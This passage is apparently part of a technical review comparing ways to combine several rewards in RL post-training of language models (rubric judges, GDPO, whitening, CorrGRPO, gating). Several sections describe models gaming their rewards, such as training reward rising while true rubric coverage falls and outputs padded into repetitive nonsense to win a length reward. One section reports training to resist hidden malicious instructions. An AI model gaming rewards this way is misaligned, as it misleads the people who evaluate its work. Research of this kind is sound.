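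Independence matters much more here than the weights. If the errors on any two of ten equally weighted criteria have a correlation of 0.3, averaging cuts the error variance to 37% of a single criterion's, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. The ten checks then reduce variance only as much as about 2.7 independent ones would, and adding more equally correlated criteria could never bring it below 30%.

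Bhattarai and colleagues' procedure makes shared errors likely. Their judge receives all the criteria in one prompt and returns all the scores in one response, so if it misreads the answer, several scores can be wrong together. Asking about each criterion in a separate call might reduce this problem, but a judge that overrates confident prose would probably still make similar mistakes in every call.

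Even if a rubric is measured perfectly, the optimizer receives only one number, so the update cannot target the criterion that a low-scoring answer missed.

The experiments do not establish how much separate checks help. Bhattarai and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on unseen rubrics from 26.1% to 71.7%, and its accuracy on the main GPQA test from 25.2% to 33.9%. But they reported only one training run and did not compare the rubric with an overall rating.

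Motwani and colleagues ran more comparisons, mostly on fiction writing. In their method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of answers on one criterion at a time. Training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with half the total weight on the newest. The table shows how often judges preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's on FictionBench, a creative-writing test.

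| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.9% |
| Full method without extra weight on the newest criterion | 72.1% |
| Pairwise comparisons, without gradual introduction of criteria | 69.6% |
| Gradual introduction, without pairwise comparisons | 55.7% |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 57.5% |

Most of the gain on fiction came from comparing answers with each other instead of giving each an absolute score. On HealthBench, introducing criteria gradually mattered more. The ordinary rubric reward improved the score by 8.3%, absolute scores with gradually introduced criteria by 13.4%, and the full method by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that absolute scores work well for medical criteria because these are easier to verify. Since their method changes both how the judge scores criteria and when training introduces them, we can't tell from these results how much checking criteria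 separately helps.

### Credit for what an answer leaves out

The case for separate checks is weaker if the checks are often wrong. Rezaei and colleagues collected human verdicts on individual criteria for 1,000 prompts and compared several judges with them. They measured how well the judges separated met criteria from unmet ones using AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The judges averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones. They did much better than chance but still made many mistakes, especially on the expert prompts, where developers need rubrics most.

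In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a kind of mistake they call vacuous credit, where a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer omits what the criterion requires. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge awards the points.

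To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the points, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements and left the required content in place. The two judges then kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the awards, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore made some difference, but most awards did not depend on it. Some deletions may have left traces of the required content behind, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

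One wrong award by the judge can reverse an update. If four answers deserve rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, GRPO gives the first an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each. If the judge wrongly adds 0.2 to the first answer's reward, its advantage becomes +1.73 and the others' become −0.58 each, so training reinforces the worst answer and discourages the other three.

Fan and Yoon observed the likely consequence when they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench. The training reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges found that the answers met less of the rubric. But they did not run the deletion test on overall ratings, and a judge giving one overall score may be just as generous to vague answers.

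Their remedy has the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. The full method also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts their weights during training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 13.02 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO, and removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, scored 13.28 without any of these changes to the rubric. Each figure comes from one training run, so the advantage of the evidence checks is uncertain.

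### Criteria that count for more than their weights

Separate checks can also distort the total even when the judge is right about every criterion, because the gap between its average scores when a criterion is met and when it is not varies by criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calls this gap the criterion's gain, Δ_k. (This Δ is a gap between scores, not the gap in quality from the dilution argument.) A criterion with weight w_k affects the total in proportion to w_k Δ_k.

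Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Suppose yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and the judge says yes to 90% of the answers that meet a criterion and 60% of those that don't. Meeting the criterion then raises the average score by 0.3 instead of 1, so the criterion has only 30% of its intended influence. Qualities that are hard to check lose influence simply because the judge is unsure about them.

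In tests with Mistral-7B as the judge, each criterion's score was based on how much more likely the model was to answer yes than no. The gain averaged 22.0 across criteria, with a standard deviation of 9.3, so a criterion one standard deviation above the average would move the total about 2.5 times as much as a criterion one standard deviation below it.

The paper shows how this can change a ranking by splitting the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

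R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the judge's remaining error. Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One answer meets the last two criteria, while another meets only the first. The answer that meets more criteria should win, and B is +0.13 in its favour. But G is −0.27, so that answer loses by 0.13 even if E is zero.

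Unequal gains can also help if the better answer meets the high-gain criteria. Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer and 86.4% when G favoured the worse one.

On PointRubric, a dataset with verified labels for each criterion, rescaling every criterion to have the same gain reduced the share of groups in perfectly correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used those labels. This happened because a criterion with a small gain often has a noisy score, and enlarging the gain also enlarges the noise. Normalising each reward by its spread is a different correction, because the spread also depends on how many answers meet the criterion.

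Reducing the scores to yes or no did far more damage, leaving only 31.4% of groups in the right order, largely because it created ties. Gunjal and colleagues' explicit reward also sums yes-or-no verdicts, which may partly explain why it performed worse than the implicit one, although its unequal weights would have broken some ties.

For each group of answers, the paper's own method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score, then clips anything outside that range to the nearer limit. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2% and had a larger effect on training. Averaged over three runs, Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after GRPO with the raw scores and 52.2 after GRPO with the clipped scores. Both GRPO setups used the same rubric and judge, so the 6.4-point gain from clipping came from how the method combined the separate scores.

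### What separate judging does about interference

Some apparent conflicts between objectives come from faulty measurement, and better checks can remove them. If a judge awards points for general caution where the rubric requires specific advice, training may produce answers that are safer but less useful. A developer might mistake the effect of this one unreliable check for a conflict between safety and helpfulness. A similar problem can arise when the judge recognises some improvements more easily than others, because the policy gets more reward for those improvements even if something equally important gets worse.

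When criteria really conflict, as safety caveats and brevity do, checking each one accurately does not remove the conflict, and the criterion with more weight has more influence on the total reward. Ordinary GRPO also cannot reward a caveat while penalising an unnecessary sentence elsewhere in the same answer, because it gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

A clean signal on one criterion can even make interference worse. Motwani and colleagues trained separate models on single criteria, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps each. The chosen criterion kept improving, but on average the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. For creative writing, their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and keeps the old ones in the total. Separate scores do make such trade-offs easier to detect, because a developer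 can plot each criterion during training. In an overall rating, an improvement in one quality can hide a decline in another.

A rubric can't detect damage to a quality it leaves out. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. If the only criterion is to mention that limewater turns milky, an answer that does so but adds irrelevant chemistry still gets full marks. They prove an upper bound on the error in the policy's gradient that is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. A more complete rubric therefore lowers the bound, though not necessarily the error itself.

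Their method looks for missing criteria during training. A model compares the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% with the original human-written rubrics to 55.0%. But the new criteria come from answers to the training prompts, so they can catch damage to an earlier skill only if that skill shows up in those answers.

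## Normalising each reward before adding them

Even if a judge scores every criterion correctly, ordinary GRPO can give answers with different strengths the same advantage, as it did with the unboxed 102 and the boxed 112. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that this throws away information the model could learn from. GDPO is meant to keep that information by normalising each reward separately before adding them.

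### How different rewards get the same advantage

Their simplest example has two answers to a prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The table shows the advantages for four possible combinations. When the advantages are not zero, answer B's is positive and answer A's is negative. The GDPO column omits GDPO's last step, which multiplies all the values by the same number.

| Rewards of A | Rewards of B | Totals | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
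|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1.0 | ±1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO divides each total's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation of the totals. With two answers, both quantities are proportional to the gap between the totals, so the gap cancels and any two unequal totals give advantages of ±0.71. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that scores higher on both rewards should get a stronger signal than one that scores higher on only one, and GDPO makes the signal twice as strong.

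In the first three rows, every method favours answer B. The methods differ only in how strongly they favour it, which determines how much this prompt counts in the update relative to other prompts. Skipping the division, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* does, also makes the second row count for more. But Liu and colleagues find that with more answers or more rewards, skipping the division adds only a few distinct advantage values, while GDPO adds many.

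In the last row, each answer scores higher on one reward, and GDPO gives no signal either. The plain-language summary by Liu and colleagues illustrates the problem with such a pair, an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one. GDPO can separate them in a larger group if the two rewards have different spreads, but not when they are the only two answers.

More generally, if two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer in a group, one rises by as much as the other falls, so their normalised values cancel. The paper gives an example with three answers, where one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. It claims that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but its own formula gives zero for all three answers. With equal weights, GDPO needs at least three rewards to get any signal from a group whose totals are all equal.

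### The three steps of GDPO

GDPO begins by applying GRPO's advantage formula to each reward separately, which gives answer i a normalised value A_k,i for reward k.

It then adds these values, using the developer's weights:

S_i = w_1 A_1,i + … + w_n A_n,i

Finally, it normalises these sums over the whole batch, which contains the answers to every prompt in the update:

Â_i = (S_i − mean_batch(S)) / (std_batch(S) + ε)

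where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The sums already average zero within each group, so the last step only rescales them. It stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, four uncorrelated rewards of equal weight would produce advantages with twice the spread of a single reward. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge when they left this step out.

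### When extra distinctions mislead

A method can produce more distinct advantages and still rank answers badly, though Liu and colleagues treat a larger number of them as a more precise training signal. The example below is invented, and its figures are calculated from GDPO's formula, not taken from the paper's results. Four answers get points for being correct, brief and clear, with equal weights.

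| Answer | Correct | Brief | Clear | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.155 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.155 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +0.155 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +0.155 |

GRPO gives no signal because every answer has a total reward of 2. GDPO separates the answers, but it reinforces the two wrong ones and discourages the two correct ones.

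Half the answers are correct, so the normalised correctness rewards are +1 and −1. Three of the four are brief, so the brief ones get +0.58 and the long one gets −1.73. The same happens with clarity. Answer 1 therefore gets 1 − 1.73 + 0.58, or −0.155. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives ±0.134, with the same signs.)

The formula penalises an answer more for missing a criterion that most of the group met. For a yes-or-no reward, the difference between meeting and missing a criterion is

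1 / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the group that meets it. The difference is 2 when half the answers meet the criterion, 2.31 when three-quarters do and 4.13 when 15 out of 16 do. It is equally large when only 1 in 16 does. GDPO therefore gives extra weight to rare successes on hard criteria, which is often useful, but also to rare failures on easy ones.

A developer who values correctness more can raise its weight, but in this example GDPO favours the correct answers only if that weight exceeds about 1.15. With GRPO, any weight above 1 is enough, and the correct answers get the full advantage of +1.

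Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule that, for each prompt, GDPO in effect divides the weight of each reward by that reward's standard deviation within the group. They note that this makes little difference to yes-or-no rewards in groups of four, where the standard deviation can take only two similar non-zero values. It matters much more for graded rewards.

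Suppose a group has two answers, a correct one that scores 0.50 for brevity and a wrong one that scores 0.51. GRPO compares totals of 1.50 and 0.51 and favours the correct answer. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so the 0.01 difference in brevity counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. The two rewards cancel, and neither answer gets any signal. Exact cancellation is unlikely in larger groups, but differences that are mostly noise can still count as much as differences that matter.

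### The GDPO experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. In tool calling, a model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. For this task, they trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four answers per prompt. Each answer received a format reward of 0 or 1 for its structure, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 for how well its function names and inputs matched the known solution. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

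| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both objectives at both sizes, so it did not simply trade accuracy for format. But its lead may come mostly from putting the two rewards on the same scale, rather than from distinct advantages. The correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's, so it can dominate a raw sum. A developer could get roughly the same scaling by dividing the correctness reward by six. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

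The failure of GRPO without division also suggests that scale matters. When all four answers to a prompt have the same correctness and differ only in format, ordinary GRPO scales that difference up to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, the advantage stays small compared with the advantages from prompts where correctness varies. That may be why the model never learned the format, although Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

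The mathematics experiment uses two competing rewards, one point for a correct answer and one for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 answers per problem. The results below are for AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
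|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Accuracy fell below the starting model in all three cases under both methods, and each time it fell less under GDPO. The difference was largest for the 1.5B model, which lost 6.7 points with GRPO and 0.4 with GDPO. (The paper's text describes 6.7 points as GDPO's lead over GRPO, but according to the table that lead is 6.3.)

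A length limit should do the most harm on AIME, where the untrained models exceeded it in most of their answers. Accuracy mostly rose on the other four mathematics tests. The length reward may not be the only cause of the AIME losses, because training cut off answers at 8,000 tokens, whereas the tests allowed 32,000.

Across the three models and five tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten cases, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer over-long answers in all fifteen. Its advantage was therefore more consistent on length, the easier objective, than on accuracy, the harder one.

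The training curves for the 1.5B model show that, under both methods, the length reward was nearly perfect within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both, but it recovered further with GDPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Normalising the rewards separately reduced the interference, but the model still learned the easy objective first and initially got worse at the hard one. Giving the length reward only to correct answers addresses this more directly.

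For coding, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 24,000 problems. They rewarded the share of test cases passed and gave a length point only for fully correct programs. In some runs, they added a third reward for code that runs without errors. The table averages the results over four sets of test problems.

| Training | Test cases passed | Over the length limit | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
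| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's test-case pass rate was 2.5 points higher than GRPO's. With three, their pass rates were about equal, although GDPO had fewer errors and fewer over-long answers. Adding the error reward lowered GDPO's pass rate by 1.4 points and raised GRPO's by 1.0. One would expect the reverse if separate normalisation reliably reduced interference, but the differences are small, and the coding table, unlike the tool-calling results, does not give averages over several runs.

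### Comparisons by other researchers

Researchers proposing other methods have since used GDPO as a baseline. They had less reason than Liu and colleagues to tune GDPO, but also less reason to favour it over GRPO.

Olaleye and colleagues compared the two on tool calling, with a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model and two, three or four rewards. The training reward in the table is the weighted average over 500 steps. It can be compared across methods but not across rows, because its maximum depends on the number of rewards. They measured accuracy on prompts not used in training.

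| Number of rewards | Training reward, GRPO | Training reward, GDPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 0.519 | 0.516 |

GDPO earned clearly more reward than GRPO in training with three and four rewards, but its accuracy on new prompts was higher only with three. With three rewards, GRPO's accuracy varied widely across the seven runs (a standard deviation of 0.076, compared with 0.012 for GDPO), so a few poor GRPO runs could explain most of the gap. That would fit Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO is more stable, but not the claim that it is generally more accurate.

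In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four coding models with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. The average scores of GRPO and GDPO over four coding benchmarks were within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models. For the 7B model, GDPO's average was 1.6 points higher.

In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an internal model at the Chinese company Meituan on mathematics, coding, writing and instruction following together. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on three of seven tests and lower on three. It scored two points higher on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and 1.7 points lower on AIME.

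Separate normalisation seems most useful when the rewards have very different scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems without using correct answers. One reward, between 0 and 1, measures how much an answer agrees with the model's other answers to the same problem. The other measures how confident the model is in each token, and its scale depends on the size of the vocabulary. When Joarder and colleagues added the raw rewards, the confidence reward influenced the gradient about ten times as much as the agreement reward did, and accuracy suffered. They therefore normalised each reward separately.

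Normalising each reward separately before adding them did not make training stable by itself. The policy still degenerated around step 240 without a penalty on the 2% of tokens most responsible for the model becoming overconfident. With the penalty, the 1.5B model kept about 89% of its best score on school mathematics problems through step 340. The scores of models trained on either reward alone fell to zero.

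### When rewards overlap

GDPO normalises each reward as if the others did not exist. If two rewards measure nearly the same thing, their sum counts it twice.

Suppose a developer gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3, and the two normalised rewards have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance of the weighted sum with the length reward, which roughly determines how fast training raises that reward, is 0.3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.1. The covariance with the accuracy reward is 1.24. Training therefore raises the length reward almost as fast as the accuracy reward, even though length has less than a third of the weight.

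Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights are meant to do. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if a developer wants the largest weighted total of the raw rewards, GRPO's sum already matches that goal and needs no correction for correlation. A correction makes sense if each weight should apply to what its reward measures independently of the others.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, blames correlated rewards for a series of failures. The book, a practitioner's record of training on one or a few processors, includes four attempts to train a search agent (a model that looks up information over several steps) with separately normalised rewards. The plain version had five rewards, for overlap with the correct answer, grounding in sources, cost, redundancy and the number of actions. Verma also calls his method GDPO and says it is his own,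 not NVIDIA's. Like NVIDIA's, it normalises each reward within the group before combining them.

None of the four versions did better than his earlier single reward, which counted good search behaviour only if the answer was correct. The plain version failed, another crashed, a third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the last had learned nothing by about step 250. The book gives no scores for the first two. The single-reward run also used a technique for preserving variety in the model's answers, so the form of the reward may not fully explain the results. This is one team's experience with one task, so it is a reason for caution rather than strong evidence against GDPO.

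Verma says the gradients partly cancelled because the rewards moved together, but rewards that rise together reinforce each other. Gradients cancel only when raising one reward lowers another. This may have happened with cost, because a more thorough search tends to be both more accurate and more expensive. Normalising the rewards could then have given the cost penalty enough influence to offset much of the reward for accuracy.

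### Removing the overlap

Several researchers have tried to correct for correlation by whitening, a transformation that makes the rewards uncorrelated while keeping each as close as possible to its original version. If A is an answer's list of normalised rewards and Σ is the matrix of correlations between them, the whitened list is

z = Σ^(−1/2) A

With two rewards of weights a and b and correlation ρ, adding the whitened rewards is the same as adding the original ones with new weights:

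v_1 = ½ [(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) + (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)]

v_2 = ½ [(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)]

If a and b are equal, the last term vanishes and both rewards get the same new weight, so whitening doesn't change the balance between them. If a is larger and the correlation is high, the last term makes v_2 negative, and training works against the second reward. Olaleye and colleagues prove that this happens whenever ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3.

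They observed the reversal when they tested their whitening method, WAS-PO, on school mathematics. Only correct answers could earn the format reward, so the correctness and format rewards were almost identical at the start, with a correlation of about 0.98. Whitening changed the weight on correctness from 1 to about 2.94 and the weight on format from 0.3 to about −2.01. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500 while accuracy kept rising, because the model had learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

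On tool calling, WAS-PO earned 3.8% more training reward than GDPO with three rewards and 3.9% more with four, and it was ahead in all ten paired runs. But its accuracy on new prompts was slightly lower with three rewards (0.438 compared with 0.446) and about 0.03 lower with four. With two rewards, it earned less reward than GDPO even in training. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend it for improving accuracy on new prompts.

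It is also unclear how much of the gain in training reward came from whitening. WAS-PO normalises each reward over the whole batch instead of within each group, and Olaleye and colleagues tested that change separately only with two rewards. In that test, batch normalisation without whitening scored slightly lower than WAS-PO, which suggests that the normalisation caused the shortfall.

Bai and colleagues combine whitening with a different way of normalising, in a method they call Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO). They are concerned about groups in which one unusual score gets most of the advantage. RDPO sorts a group's scores for one reward and compresses the gap between each pair of neighbours:

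gap_j = log(1 + |r_(j+1) − r_j| / (β σ))

Here σ measures the typical spread of that reward in the batch, and β controls the strength of the compression. If βσ is 0.1, compression reduces the ratio between a gap of 4.7 and a gap of 0.1 from 47 to about 5.6. RDPO spaces the answers according to these compressed gaps and maps their positions onto a bell curve. It then whitens the rewards that apply to the task, adds them and rescales the results over the batch, as GDPO does.

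On the smaller Meituan model, RDPO scored higher than GDPO on six of seven tests, including IFEval, where it scored 83.6 compared with GDPO's 78.6. But on creative writing, which was part of the training, RDPO scored 21.5 and GDPO 24.0, both below the model's score of 30.1 before any of this training. The new normalisation and whitening each raised IFEval by about three points when used alone.

The effect of whitening there is hard to interpret. Instruction following has two rewards, which RDPO adds with equal weights. Whitening should leave the balance between them unchanged, by the formula above, if they have equal variance after normalisation. It can still change how much instruction following counts compared with the other three tasks. That may be what helped, or the improvement may be partly chance, since the tables don't show how much results vary between runs.

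Bai and colleagues then used RDPO to train LongCat-Flash, Meituan's larger model. RDPO training scored higher than GRPO training on 12 of 14 tests, with the largest gain on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, from 65.8% to 76.1%. Creative writing improved this time, from 82.5% to 89.0%. The comparison did not include GDPO, so it shows that the whole method can work at a larger scale but not that whitening improves on separate normalisation.

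Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, takes correlation into account without normalising the rewards before adding them. It keeps GRPO's numerator and changes only the denominator:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (√(Σ_l Σ_m ρ_lm) + ε)

R_i is the answer's total reward, and ρ_lm is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group. CorrGRPO's denominator uses these correlations, so the scale of a reward doesn't affect it. Ordinary GRPO's denominator effectively uses covariances, which depend on scale as well as correlation. In one example by Hu and colleagues, a single large-scale reward accounts for 91% of the variance in GRPO's denominator, even though the other two rewards are almost perfectly correlated.

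For two rewards, the square root is √(2 + 2ρ), so advantages shrink when the rewards agree and grow when they conflict. This could cause trouble if two rewards on different scales are perfectly opposed, because the square root is then zero and the formula divides by ε alone, which makes the advantages very large.

Within a group, CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by one positive number, so tied answers stay tied, and the four answers in the earlier example would all still get zero. Yet CorrGRPO had a higher average score than GDPO for all four coding models. With CorrGRPO, the 7B model solved 24.1% of the LeetCode test problems (about 55 out of 228), compared with 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. If these results hold up, much of the benefit of reward normalisation may come from how much each prompt counts, or from the overall size of the updates, rather than from distinguishing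 answers with the same total reward.

Hu and colleagues also tested a sharper conflict, between completing a user's task and resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material the model reads. Both rewards were 0 or 1 and had equal weight. On Agent Security Bench, which was not used in training, GRPO reduced a 7B Qwen2.5 model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 64.75% to 30.00%, while CorrGRPO reduced it only to 59.75%. The other two models completed at least as many of these tasks after training with either method as before, and both completed more after CorrGRPO than after GRPO.

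## Ranking objectives instead of weighting them

Separate normalisation, whitening and CorrGRPO change how much each reward counts, but all three still add the rewards together. A high score on minor criteria can therefore make up for failure on an important one, which is known as compensation. A developer can prevent this by ranking the criteria, so that the minor ones count only once an answer meets the essential one.

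### How minor criteria outscore an essential one

Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm. The invented rubric below uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Lists other possible causes | 0.3 | no | yes |
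| Describes the tests a hospital would run | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Names risk factors for heart disease | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Suggests changes to diet and exercise | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Weighted share | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Answer B scores higher even though it doesn't mention the ambulance. Raising the essential criterion's weight above 1.2 would reverse the order, but each additional optional criterion raises that threshold by 0.3. The rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* have 20 to 30 criteria. With 29 optional criteria, the essential one would need a weight above 8.7.

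A gate gives any answer that fails the essential criterion a reward of zero, so answer A ranks first whatever the weights. A gate differs from a very large weight when no answer in the group mentions the ambulance. The large weight still lets the optional criteria decide which answers training reinforces, while the gate gives every answer zero, so the group provides no training signal.

Training tends to make up for failures on hard criteria with gains on easy ones, because a summed reward gives the same credit for either when their weights are equal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the penalty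 for deleting the key advice was no larger than the judge's noise.

### When one objective is much easier than another

Liu and colleagues tested whether weights could make DeepSeek-R1-7B put correctness ahead of brevity. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the 4,000-token length reward. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, under both GRPO and GDPO.

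A simple calculation that ignores normalisation suggests why. If a short answer always earns the length reward, a long answer is worth writing only if the extra reasoning raises the chance of being correct by more than the length weight. With a weight of 0.5, the gain must exceed 50 percentage points, which few problems are likely to offer, but with a weight of 0.25 it only has to exceed 25.

Liu and colleagues then made the length reward conditional on correctness:

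r_length = 1 if the answer is correct and within the limit, otherwise 0

This changes the model's incentive most on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time within the limit and 25% of the time beyond it. With equal weights and the plain length reward, short answers earn 1.10 on average and long ones earn 0.25. With the conditioned reward, short answers earn only 0.20, so long answers earn more.

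| Test | Measure | Before | Plain, GRPO | Plain, GDPO | Conditioned, GRPO | Conditioned, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 57.7% |
| AIME | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC | Accuracy | 82.9% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 85.9% |
| AMC | Over the limit | 57.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Olympiad | Accuracy | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
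| Olympiad | Over the limit | 60.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 10.3% | 6.2% |

On AIME, conditioning raised accuracy under both methods, but only GDPO ended with higher accuracy than the starting model. Its lead of 2.3 points amounts to less than one of the test's 30 problems, and Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for this experiment. The drawback of conditioning was more over-long answers, as expected from the calculation.

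Conditioning did not help GRPO consistently. GRPO's accuracy on AMC and Olympiad was about a point lower than with the plain length reward. Under both methods, however, conditioning made the weights more useful for adjusting the trade-off. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies the same remedy to encourage longer reasoning. In its experiments, the model's reasoning shrank sharply after about 70 training steps as the model began to guess. A reward for length made it produce repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length. A reward for approaching a target length produced the right length, but the model did not use the extra space to solve the task. The proposed method therefore rewards length only when the final answer is correct.

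### Gates and groups in rubrics

A rubric can have several essential criteria, so a gate needs a rule for answers that partly meet them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use two such gates, which they call masks, to train a model that handles images and text:

reward = m_content × m_format × Σ w_k s_k

Here s_k is the score for criterion k, between 0 and 1, and w_k is its weight. The content mask m_content is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. An answer with essential scores of 1 and 0.5 keeps its reward, while one with two scores of 0.5 loses all of it. The format mask m_format is 0 if the answer repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages.

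Whether an answer passes the content mask depends partly on the other answers in its group, because Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group before applying the mask. If three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion and the threshold for stretching is 0.5, their scores become 0, 0.33 and 1. The middle answer then fails, although its original score would have passed.

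Yu and colleagues compared their method with a reward that checks only the final answer. On three sets of training data, their method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, while the simpler reward averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The starting model scored 73.5. But the methods differ in much more than the masks, including the rubric and how the judge checks it, so the comparison does not show how much the masks contributed.

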